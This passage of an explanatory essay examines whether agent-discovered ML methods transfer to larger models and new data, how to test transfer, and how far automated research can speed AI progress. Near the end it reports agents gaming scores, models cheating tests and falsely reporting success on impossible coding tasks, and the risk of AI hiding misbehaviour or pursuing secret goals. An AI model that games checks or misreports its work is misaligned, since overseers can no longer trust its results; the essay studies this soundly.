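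The agent retested the training settings on CIFAR-100 but mostly left the inherited architecture alone, so harmful parts of the architecture could have gone unnoticed. The study therefore doesn't establish that only the architecture transfers. One architectural choice that the agent did recheck had the same result on both datasets. In the filters that encode where things are in an image, a width of seven was worse than five, by 0.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.34 on CIFAR-100.

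The last stage, on ImageNet, doesn't help with the comparison because the agent tried only architecture changes there. It kept two of the 18 changes, which together gained 0.26 points, and the final model had 20% more parameters than the starting model.

### From 12 layers to 24

Karpathy describes the best-known transfer of an agent's recipe in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which records a contest based on his code for training small language models. Contestants try to minimise the time that eight H100 chips need to train a model that matches GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. A private version of Autoresearch looked for improvements on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy applied them to a 24-layer one. Training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

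The roughly 20 changes were mostly repairs and adjustments. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) lists scaling factors for normalization, gaps in regularization (measures that discourage overfitting), attention settings, the AdamW optimizer's averaging settings and the weights' starting values. METR lists the result among anecdotes of autonomous contributions, but Karpathy's measurements are more careful than the word "anecdotes" suggests.

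Seven identical runs of the previous recipe scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three fell below GPT-2's score of 0.2565. Those seven runs averaged 0.257, while five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, despite training on about 8% less text per parameter. If the five runs varied as much as the seven, the difference is about four times its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Loss improved much less, from 0.71854 to 0.71808, so Karpathy didn't shorten the training further.

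The result shows that the agent's changes worked together on the larger model, but a few of them may not have helped, because the leaderboard entry only tests them as a bundle. The entry also doesn't give the time saved on the 12-layer model, so the transfer ratio can't be calculated. The previous recipe hadn't been tuned through hundreds of experiments at 24 layers either. Equally extensive tuning there might have saved as much time, though each experiment would have needed much more compute.

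The two settings were also similar, since they used the same data and code and, as Fortune (2026) points out, the larger model was still fairly small. The code probably helped too, because the agent was improving a recipe that already adjusted to the size of the model, much as Qiu and colleagues' rules did for Muon and other optimizers. Karpathy (2025) explains in *nanochat* that the user chooses only the number of layers, and the program calculates the model's width, learning rates, weight decay and other settings from that. He accepts a change only if it is principled enough to work at every depth.

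The batch size initially had no such rule. Karpathy had set it to about half a million tokens by tuning the 12-layer model, then found that a million worked better for a 26-layer model. Doubling the batch size and slightly cutting the amount of training text reduced the training time from 2.91 hours to 2.76. He then wrote a formula that calculates the batch size from the number of layers.

In the public Autoresearch run that Garry's List reproduces, the agent might have moved the batch size in the wrong direction by halving it from 524,000 tokens to 262,000. That was a sensible response to the five-minute limit, but it left the batch at about a quarter of the size that worked best for the 26-layer model. The agent also kept a gradual warm-up of the learning rate, but neither its benefit nor that of a random seed that had looked promising reproduced in a later overnight run.

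Karpathy later reported that a second round had cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. The agent added some new pieces of architecture and did more tuning. It did this partly by borrowing what people had already found in another contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, where Karpathy had told it to look for ideas.

### Faults, balances and luck

These cases suggest the hypothesis that whether a change carries over depends on why it helped. A change that corrects a fault is likely to help wherever the fault exists. If a network lacks a useful scaling factor at 12 layers, the same code will lack it at 24. A setting that balances two drawbacks is less likely to keep its best value. Mixup, for instance, reduces memorising but slows learning, and the right balance depends on the amount of data and the size of the model. A change that scored well only by chance has no advantage to carry over.

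| Change | Likely type | Result in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's 20 or so nanochat changes | Mostly faults, some balances | Helped as a bundle on a deeper model |
| Batch size tuned at 12 layers | Balance | Too small at 26 layers |
| Mixup and drop-path choices | Balance | Reversed on new data with a larger model |
| Learning-rate warm-up | Possibly luck | Benefit didn't reproduce in a new run |

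The evidence for this hypothesis is thin because nobody sorted the changes into these types before testing them, and it is easy to call a change a fault once it has transferred. The AdamW settings in Karpathy's bundle look like balances, yet they transferred to the larger model without obvious harm. The difference in results could be explained equally well by how much the experimental conditions changed, since Karpathy changed only the size of the model while Safdar and Saadeldin also changed the data.

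Architecture changes don't always transfer the way repairs do. HybridNorm, for example, failed in Zhao and colleagues' larger models. Transfer may depend less on whether a change alters the architecture or the training settings than on whether it relies on something that differs under the new conditions.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by labeling each of the 20 nanochat changes as repairing a fault or adjusting a balance before seeing any further results. They could then remove the changes one at a time from the 24-layer model, with several seeds for each, and repeat the test on different data. If the hypothesis is right, removing a repair should hurt performance in most settings, while removing an adjustment should have varied effects and sometimes improve performance.

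## What evidence would establish transfer?

A method can do well in a new setting for reasons that have nothing to do with the method. Someone may have repaired it for the test, picked a setting that suited it or neglected the baseline. A convincing test has to rule out such explanations, and no single experiment rules out all of them. The table lists nine steps and the rival explanation that each one removes:

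| Step | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Freeze the method before testing | Someone adapted it to the new setting |
| Choose the new settings in advance | The researchers reported only the settings where it worked |
| Tune the baseline and the method equally | The baseline was weak |
| Test several discovered methods | The one that transferred was a lucky exception |
| Include a setting where the method shouldn't help | Almost any change would have helped |
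| Remove components one at a time | A familiar part of the method did all the work |
| Repeat the test at several model sizes | The gain exists only in small models |
| Have other people replicate it | The result depends on one team's code or hardware |
| Watch whether practitioners keep using it | The gain is too small or too awkward to matter |

### Fixing the terms in advance

Freezing a method means recording its code and the rule for tuning it before anyone sees a result from the new setting. The rule can allow ten trials to find a new learning rate, for example, but not a new component. If the frozen version fails and someone repairs it, the repaired version needs its own test. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) describes such a repair. Its algorithm, which fits equations to data, could break down on problems very unlike those used in the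 search, but the researchers could largely repair it when the mismatch was milder.

The same algorithm shows why researchers should choose the settings beforehand. The search used a single accuracy target, and the resulting algorithm worked well at lower targets but failed at higher ones. If researchers tested both and reported only the lower targets, the transfer would look like a complete success.

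Researchers should also decide in advance how to combine the results, because an average can hide failures. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents post-trained a base model and compared it with the developer's assistant version on tasks the agents had never seen. The agents' model closed 97% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. It scored far higher than the developer's version on tasks that take many steps (78.8 against 65.9) but far lower on logic (63.7 against 81.0) and mathematics (29.7 against 42.2). Without the many-step tasks, it trailed by 4.2 points. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports similarly mixed results when agents wrote down lessons from one research task and used them on another. Most models improved on average, but their scores fell on some tasks, partly because they applied tactics that suited only the first task.

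### Finding out what carries over

Tuning two optimizers equally well can require different settings. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would handicap at least one of them. They also found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so researchers should compare finished runs.

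Testing several methods matters because the method that wins the search may not transfer best. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) compares four agents whose improved versions of human-written algorithms were then tested on larger problems. On a scheduling problem, all four versions still beat the original, with average gaps of 0.45% to 1.08% compared with the original's 2.05% (lower is better). But on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the GPT agent's version fell from first in training to last in the test. Testing every method also gives a success rate, which is better evidence about the agents than one success.

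Removing components shows which parts of a method produce its gains. Suppose a method gains three points in a new setting and still gains three after researchers remove the agent's new loss function. The loss function then added nothing there, even if it helped in the original setting. Researchers should also remove parts in pairs, because if two parts do the same job, removing either one alone makes no difference.

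### Unsatz and its control worlds

The step that researchers most often leave out is testing the method in a setting where it shouldn't help. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a benchmark from November, includes such a setting in its test of whether agents can carry a scientific mechanism from one artificial world to another.

Each world is a simulated system that a program generates from a private seed. In one, two populations never compete directly, but each lives on a hidden resource that the other uses up. The agent sees only noisy measurements and a short description. Within a limited budget, it runs experiments, such as adding to one population or holding it fixed, and writes equations to explain the results. A separate program fits the numbers in those equations.

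The agent solves a world if its equations predict hidden experiments closely enough. The hidden experiments start from unfamiliar conditions, involve new interventions or run several times longer, so they can expose equations that merely fit the agent's own data. In one ecology world, a DeepSeek model revised its equations and cut the error on its own data by 76%, but its error on the hidden experiments rose from 0.29 to 126.

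A transfer problem has three worlds. The generator creates a mechanism and puts it into a first world and a related world, but the mechanism acts on different variables within different equations in each. The control world is identical to the related world except that it has a different mechanism. If equations from the first world help the agent in the related world but not in the control world, the shared mechanism is probably the reason. If they help equally in both, the agent may benefit from seeing any well-written set of equations.

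Nine models each took on four transfer problems, which gives 36 studies. After the model had investigated the first world, fresh copies of it investigated the other two from three starting points. One study produced no equations to carry over, so two of the rows have 35:

| What the fresh copy started with | Related world solved | Control world solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 35 (11%) | 1 of 35 (3%) |
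| The model's own equations from the first world | 6 of 35 (17%) | 0 of 35 (0%) |
| The true equations of the first world | 10 of 36 (28%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

Carrying over a model's own equations raised its success rate by 6 percentage points in the related world and lowered it by 3 in the control world. The true equations raised it by 16 points in the related world and 3 in the control world.

A model's own equations were usually wrong, which limited how much they could help. In the six studies where the model had solved the first world, copies that started with its equations solved the related world five times, compared with twice for copies that started with nothing. In the other 29 studies, copies with the equations solved the related world once, compared with twice for copies without them.

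Ji and colleagues also pooled the results by whether the copy had correct equations, either the true ones or its own. Copies with correct equations solved the related world in 15 of 42 attempts (36%), and copies without them in 5 of 64 (8%). A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 500. In the control world, copies with correct equations succeeded in 2 of 42 attempts, and copies without them in 1 of 64.

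### What such small counts can establish

This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because five solutions out of six and two out of six differ by only three studies. If the equations made no difference and three outcomes changed by luck, all three changes would favour the equations one time in eight.

The 36 studies also share only four transfer problems. In each of the four, more models solved the related world when given the true equations than when given none. If the equations were useless and ties were impossible, that would happen by chance one time in 16. The pooled result is therefore good evidence that these models used these four mechanisms, but much weaker evidence that they would use others.

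The control is also weak. Models solved it only three times across all starting points, so a harmful effect would have been hard to detect. Copies with correct equations solved it 5% of the time, compared with 2% for copies without them, so the data can't rule out a small general benefit from starting with equations.

Researchers could use the same design for training methods. For the posterior-label method from Anthropic's April study, a good control would be a task where the strong model's predictions before training are no better than guessing. If the method still beat the baseline there, its gain would have to come from something other than those predictions.

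### How much ten successes prove

Suppose a frozen method beats a tuned baseline in ten out of ten independent settings. A method that works in only 74% of settings would manage this about 5% of the time, since 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, ten successes therefore support only a success rate above about 74%. After n successes and no failures, the limit is:

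lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes without a failure | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 37% |
| 5 | above 55% |
| 10 | above 74% |
| 20 | above 86% |
| 59 | above 95% |

A single failure lowers the success rate that ten trials can support by a lot. Nine successes out of ten support only a rate above 61%, and eight support a rate above 49%.

Most transfer tests are near the top of this table. *JANUS* (2026), a system for long research projects, tested its discoveries on a new workload for a chip program, new text for a small language model, and a new language variety for a model that turns spelling into pronunciation. Its combined score remained the highest of the systems compared. But even clear success in all three tests would only support a success rate above 37%.

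The calculation assumes that the results are independent, but results on related benchmarks often aren't. If ten benchmarks consist of five pairs that always agree, they provide five independent results, and ten successes support a success rate above 55%, not 74%. If all ten use the same model and the method exploits a quirk of that model, the method may succeed or fail on all of them together, in which case they count as one result.

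When results are only partly related, a common approximation for the number of independent settings is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the results in two settings. With ten settings and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 10/2.8, or about 3.6.

What counts as a setting also depends on the claim. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) took a scaffold that an AI system had repeatedly improved and tested it with three models on two benchmarks. That makes six comparisons, but the sample is only two for the claim that the scaffold would help on other benchmarks. On one of the two, the gains were smaller and the strongest model's score barely changed.

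### Climbing a ladder of model sizes

Testing a method at several model sizes shows whether its gain grows or shrinks with scale. Suppose a method beats a tuned baseline by 4 points at 100 million parameters, 3 points at 1 billion and 2 points at 10 billion. If that trend continued, the gain at 100 billion would be 1 point.

If the gain keeps falling by a point at each step, it will be 1 point at 100 billion parameters and zero at a trillion. If it shrinks by a constant proportion, it will be about 1.4 points at 100 billion, because halving over two steps means losing about 29% at each. It might also level off at 2 points. Measurements at three sizes aren't enough to determine which pattern is right.

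Noise adds to the uncertainty. If each measured gain has a standard error of half a point, the straight-line forecast of 1 point has a 95% range of about −0.5 to 2.5, even if a straight line is the correct pattern. The ladder suggests that the method will still help a little at the next size, but it may do nothing. Forecasts from real ladders can also fail. One extrapolation predicted that Muon would not beat AdamW in a large model, but it did.

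Larger projects use longer training runs as well as larger models. In Wen, Hall and colleagues' experiments, Muon was the best optimizer for shorter training runs, but SOAP and Kron overtook it when models trained on at least eight times the standard amount of text per parameter. A series of tests at increasing scale should therefore increase both training length and model size.

### Replication and use

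Replication is useful because another team will usually make different choices without meaning to. For example, two studies compared many of the same optimizers at about the same time. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon clearly beat Mars, a refinement of AdamW, but *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* ranked Mars above Muon.

Wen, Hall and colleagues think the rankings differ mainly because of batch size. The other team did its most careful tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen, Hall and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches suit a team with few chips, but they make training noisier, which favours optimizers like Mars that average out the noise. Both rankings could be right for their own conditions. If either team had repeated its own experiment with new seeds, it would have got the same ranking and missed the effect of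 batch size.

Continued use by practitioners tests what experiments leave out, such as whether a method is easy to maintain and works with the rest of a production system. Wen, Hall and colleagues point out that, apart from Muon, few of the new optimizers have been widely adopted for large models. Adoption is imperfect evidence, because developers also follow fashion and avoid good methods that would require rewriting their code. It is more convincing when a developer could have dropped a method but keeps it in the next model.

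### Benchmarks that test on other datasets

Some benchmarks build part of this protocol into the score. The *discobench blog* argues that most earlier benchmarks check whether a trained model works on new examples, when they should check whether the agent's algorithm can train good models on new datasets.

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoGen, which makes that separation automatically. DiscoGen covers 14 areas of machine learning and can generate about 100 billion tasks by varying the datasets, the parts of the algorithm the agent may change and a few other options. For example, an agent might have to write a loss function for image classifiers while experimenting on four image datasets. When the agent finishes, DiscoGen sets up the hidden datasets, restores every file the agent wasn't supposed to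 change and trains new models with the agent's loss function.

DiscoBench is a fixed selection of these tasks for comparing agents. Goldie and colleagues rate the agents' algorithms and the standard ones with Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons:

| | Runs with a working algorithm | Rating on discovery datasets | Rating on hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
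| Standard algorithms | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |

Based on these ratings, the standard algorithms should beat DeepSeek's in about 64% of comparisons on the discovery datasets and 70% on the hidden ones. The gap also widened for Devstral2 but narrowed for GPT-OSS, so the evidence of overfitting is only modest. All three are open models from 2025, so the ratings are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

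Rankings changed more than average scores did. Goldie and colleagues grouped the tasks by how they ranked the agents and the standard algorithms on the discovery datasets, but tasks in the same group mostly no longer had similar rankings on the hidden datasets. The algorithms that did best during discovery generally didn't transfer well. Two that did transfer had been good but not the best, which is another reason to test several.

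Goldie and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 improve the instructions for a DeepSeek agent over 30 rounds. Instructions refined on 30 different tasks led to better algorithms on hidden datasets than instructions refined on one task, with ratings of 1067 and 965. In areas of machine learning not used in the refinement, the ratings were 1024 and 983, with overlapping error ranges. Refining on a wider variety of tasks did not steadily improve results on the discovery datasets, so the pattern would not have been visible without hidden datasets.

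The number of hidden datasets can overstate the number of independent tests. One of DiscoBench's image tasks lets agents experiment on CIFAR-10 and then tests them on five hidden datasets, but two of these are altered versions of CIFAR-10, so they aren't fully independent of the discovery data or of each other.

Lyu and colleagues found mixed evidence of transfer in their MLS-Bench tasks, where they marked one setting in each task as different from the rest. Most models, especially the strong ones, narrowed the gap between that setting and the others as they refined their methods. But when an evolutionary search had access to only two of a task's three settings, its scores held steady or rose on those two and fell on the third.

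### When the test costs more than the discovery

This protocol can take far more computing than finding the method did. Suppose an agent makes its discovery in 1,000 five-minute experiments on one chip, or about 83 hours of computing. A model ten times larger usually trains on about ten times as much text, so each run takes about 100 times as much computing. Five runs of the method and five of the baseline would take another 83 hours, as long as the discovery took. At 100 times the original size, the same ten runs would take about 8,300 hours.

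Lyu and colleagues call this problem "scalable discovery under unscalable verification". Agents keep lowering the cost of generating ideas, but not the cost of a large training run. Goldie and colleagues' project required about $1,600 in model fees and 35,000 hours of chip time. At an assumed $2 an hour, the chip time would cost $70,000, more than 40 times the model fees.

The test is worth running when enough training spending depends on the result. At $2 an hour, its 8,300 hours cost about $17,000. A company about to spend $10 million on training a model would save $500,000 with a method that cuts the cost by 5%, so the test is cheap by comparison. Someone who only trains small models has no reason to run it.

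The steps also differ greatly in price, and a method that fails a cheap one needn't go on to the expensive ones. By value for money, a reasonable order is:

1. **Freezing the method and choosing the settings.** This takes an afternoon of writing and no computing.
2. **Tuning the baseline.** It is cheap at the original size, and weak baselines have explained much of the claimed advantage of new optimizers.
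3. **Trying several methods on new datasets at the original size.** In the example above, five methods and a baseline, with five runs each on three datasets, would take 7.5 hours.
4. **Removing components.** Ten removals with three seeds each would take 2.5 hours, and every part that turns out to be useless is one fewer to carry to larger models.
5. **Adding a control setting.** It costs no more than any other setting, but researchers first need an explanation of why the method works, and they often lack one for an agent's discovery.
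6. **Moving up one size.** This costs as much as the discovery, so only the methods that survive the earlier steps should get this far.
7. **Independent replication.** Other people bear most of the cost, which published code and logs can reduce.
8. **Testing at the largest sizes.** This makes sense only for a method that someone intends to use there.
9. **Watching adoption.** It costs nothing, but the answer comes too late for anyone deciding whether to be an early user.

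Stopping early can discard methods like Hyperball, whose benefits appear only in larger models. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by testing a few randomly chosen rejected methods at the next model size.

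## How far can structured tasks alone carry research?

If most AI progress came from work that a program can grade, agents' weakness at open-ended research might not slow progress much. Researchers on several sides of the debate agree that agents can speed up gradable work, but disagree about how much of AI research is gradable and how much of the rest people could make gradable.

### Three expectations

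Wen and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's April study, argue that automated research is already practical on problems with a clear score. They expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimise against. Their project shows why this is hard, since nobody on the team had predicted the tricks agents used to raise their scores.

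In AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect faster progress on narrow, checkable goals, such as making AI systems run more efficiently, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress. Progress might also depend on computing power, on data from real-world experiments, or on something nobody has noticed because it isn't yet holding research back. They found one such bottleneck in the two trials of their shadow evaluations, but they are unsure whether AI systems have to overcome it to improve themselves.

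In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) apply similar reasoning to AI's effects on society. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI changes society. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence.

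Clark is more optimistic because he thinks AI research rarely needs a great idea like the transformer. Researchers mostly enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Even fairly uncreative agents could do this, so he expects them to be able to improve their successors, though more slowly than inventive agents would. He still thinks some creativity is necessary, so he gives full automation only a 30% chance by the end of 2027, compared with 60% by the end of 2028. If it hasn't happened by then, he will conclude that current methods are fundamentally deficient. He wrote this in May 2026, before AI solved several famous problems in mathematics.

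Clark's argument depends on whether agents can check their repairs with little compute. Some faults, like the one that made training with SOAP break down, do serious harm only in larger models, where hundreds of trials would take more compute than an agent has.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If p is the share of the original time spent on that part, and s is how many times faster it becomes:

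overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent on coding and experiments. If agents do this half 100 times faster, it takes half a day instead of 50. The other half still takes 50 days, so the whole project takes 50.5 days and is only about twice as fast.

| Share of the work that becomes 100 times faster | Overall speedup | Limit if that share took no time at all |
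|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

If half of the work stays slow, even infinitely fast agents can at most double the pace of research. Automating a little more has a much larger effect when little slow work is left. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99%, for example, raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. Explosive progress would therefore require automating nearly everything, including the decisions that are hardest to grade.

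Anthropic has already run into this limit. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that agents now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Employees also come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### Why the slow share can shrink

The law assumes that people keep doing the same job in the same way, but a laboratory can reorganise its work. Suppose a ten-week project consists of five weeks of coding and experiments and five weeks of deciding what to try and judging the results. Making the first half 100 times faster roughly halves the total. Suppose the team then finds a score that lets automated trials replace three weeks of deliberation. Eight of the original ten weeks of work are then 100 times faster, and the project takes 2.08 weeks, a speedup of 4.8 times.

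But designing the score also takes time. If it took a week, the speedup would fall to 3.2 times, although later projects could use the same score. Wen and colleagues predict this shift in effort. It helps more when many projects share a question than when each project needs a new definition of success.

Laboratories can also automate some of the checking. Anthropic has a Claude model review proposed changes to its code. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. That reduces the checking left for people but does not eliminate it.

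Choosing the next step in an investigation may be partly automatable too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them to propose the next step. A Claude judge, given each session's outcome, rated the proposal from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time. The models seem to be improving at spotting poor decisions, but the test doesn't show that they would direct a whole project better than a person.

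Anthropic argues that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each person could direct much more work. By Amdahl's law, if setting directions took 5% of the original time and everything else took none, research would become 20 times faster. It would then stop accelerating unless setting directions also took less time. Clark is one of the essay's two main authors, so its agreement with his forecast isn't independent support.

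Some of the gain also comes from doing more work, not from finishing the same work sooner. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes didn't bring the next model four years closer.

### What laboratories report about their own pace

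The leading laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rates how much of the work AI does, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how researchers use agents. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, describes a report by Google DeepMind. The figures measure different things:

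| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | The share of work in which Claude did most of a task and people supervised, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Anthropic: about 4 times as much output with AI | The median estimate by 130 research staff, in March 2026, of how AI affected their own output |
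| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August 2026 | How long agents ran, in eight-hour days, compared with how long people worked |
| Google DeepMind: 88% of code changes still needed a person | The share of changes that someone had to steer or contribute to |

None of these is a measure of how fast AI research is advancing. The 26% uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI leads, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person corrects its course and approves the result. If the 26% were a share of the time people used to spend, and that work now took no time, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

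Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff estimated, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays include time agents spent on failed attempts. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a tiny part of what agents produced. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law predicts.

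Google DeepMind reported in October that AI hadn't significantly accelerated its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

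Both statements could be true. If progress would otherwise have slowed by 30% as easy improvements ran out, and AI made up the difference, the index would keep rising at its old rate even though AI had contributed a great deal. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But the October report is based on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu didn't say how large the effect was.

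An outside estimate exists only for Anthropic. A team from METR spent 11 weeks there and reported its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) covers in detail. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

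METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Other researchers can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

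Anthropic's August risk report compares the pace of research with what it would have been without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes, while METR's index compares it with the past. In the public version of the report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate was just below two, and it accepted that the true figure might be higher. The difference matters because companies use such thresholds to decide when they need stronger precautions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

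METR's estimate is good evidence that AI can accelerate progress on well-defined tasks while people still make many of the decisions. It fits Clark's view but doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan, who also expected faster progress on such tasks. The index consists largely of problems with clear answers, so its growth rate could double even if open-ended abilities improved no faster than before.

### Research whose errors people can't catch

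Slow progress isn't the only risk of relying on checkable tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong conclusion that an AI system is safe. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. In others, human judgement is systematically flawed. Their argument has four steps:

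1. Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.
2. Deciding what those proxies imply about the powerful AI is a task on which people make errors that other people don't notice.
3. Training agents to win human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
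4. A mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

The argument applies even if agents aren't trying to sabotage the research, because they may make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested.

Correct papers can also lead to a wrong conclusion when they share an assumption. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, and each result is twice as likely if the next model is safe as if it is secretly pursuing its own goals. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety, leaving a 0.1% chance of danger. If all ten depend on the same doubtful theory of how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would make the odds 2 to 1 and the chance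 of danger 33%. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions, and people may not know which ones.

Scientists have usually corrected such errors through further experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Their mistake lasted for decades without doing serious harm, but with a system that could cause a catastrophe, researchers might discover their error only when the catastrophe happens.

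Structured tasks may therefore help less with safety than with capabilities. A company can usually measure whether a new model is better at coding, so a bad method soon shows up in the scores. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, similarly suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide misbehaviour. They add that automation could also help, because agents leave detailed records and people could spend the time they save on oversight. They recommend that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

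Bowkis and colleagues make their argument without measuring how many serious errors escape review. People caught most of the current failures they cite. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These rates show that agents produce misleading work under pressure, but they can't include errors that nobody notices.

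People could also respond to unreliable research by trusting it less. A thousand agent-written papers might then change their minds no more than ten papers from trusted colleagues. Automation would save less work than its supporters hope, but it wouldn't create false confidence. However, people would struggle to judge how much to discount the papers without knowing how many contain hidden errors.

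### Who checks the proxies?

The obvious remedy is to build better proxies, where Wen and colleagues expect people's effort to go, but those proxies need checking too. Suppose researchers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Such designs are hard to grade, so the researchers train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can easily grade predictions. If those tests score a polished excuse as honest, the agent can predict the results perfectly and learn the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a training proxy can be no better than the evaluations behind it. If agents later design the metrics, a flaw in one metric could spread to every project that optimises it.

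Researchers could check a proxy by learning enough about how models generalise to predict when success on it will carry over to the real task. They could also help people judge the real task directly, for example by dividing a large claim into parts that are easier to assess, or by having two AI systems debate it while a person decides which is right. But some of the parts will still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. Existing methods also don't handle cases where the errors in different parts are related, as in the example of the ten papers.

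Researchers can test these methods on problems where somebody already knows the answer. They could give non-experts a problem that only specialists can judge and see whether the method brings the non-experts' judgments closer to the specialists'. They could also use finished research that the agent hasn't seen, as the shadow evaluations did. If a proxy agrees with experts on 95 of 100 such problems, researchers have some reason to trust it on similar ones. It could still fail on a system more capable than any person, where researchers would have no expert answer to check it against.

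Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team plant errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. If the second team found 45 of 50, its detection rate for planted errors would be 90%. Repeating the exercise with different reviewers and kinds of error would show which checks work best, but it wouldn't give a detection rate for errors that neither team could imagine.
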